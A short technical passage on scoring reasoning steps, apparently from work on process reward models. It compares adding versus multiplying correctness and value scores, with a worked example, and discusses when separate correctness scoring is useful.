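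Adding the scores lets a high value make up for an error. In the earlier example, a weak model succeeds 15% of the time from the valid prefix and 40% of the time from the flawed one. Suppose their correctness scores are 0.95 and 0.10. When β is 1, the valid prefix totals 1.10 and the flawed one 0.50. When β is 3.5, the flawed prefix ranks higher, with 1.50 against 1.48. Multiplying the scores, as Fadeeva and colleagues do, keeps the valid prefix ahead. A developer who needs sound reasoning could also reject steps below a fixed correctness score and use value only to rank the rest, though this would discard any valid step that the judge scores too low.

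Scoring correctness separately from value is most useful when a developer's response to a low value depends on whether the step is correct. If the step looks sound but the policy seldom finishes from it, a stronger model could take over, or the policy could practise that route. If the step looks false, the policy should go back and replace it. A high value after a false step is also useful to know about, because the answer may well be right even though the explanation shouldn't be shown to a student. If only the answer matters and a program can check it, the correctness score adds little to a value estimated for the right policy.
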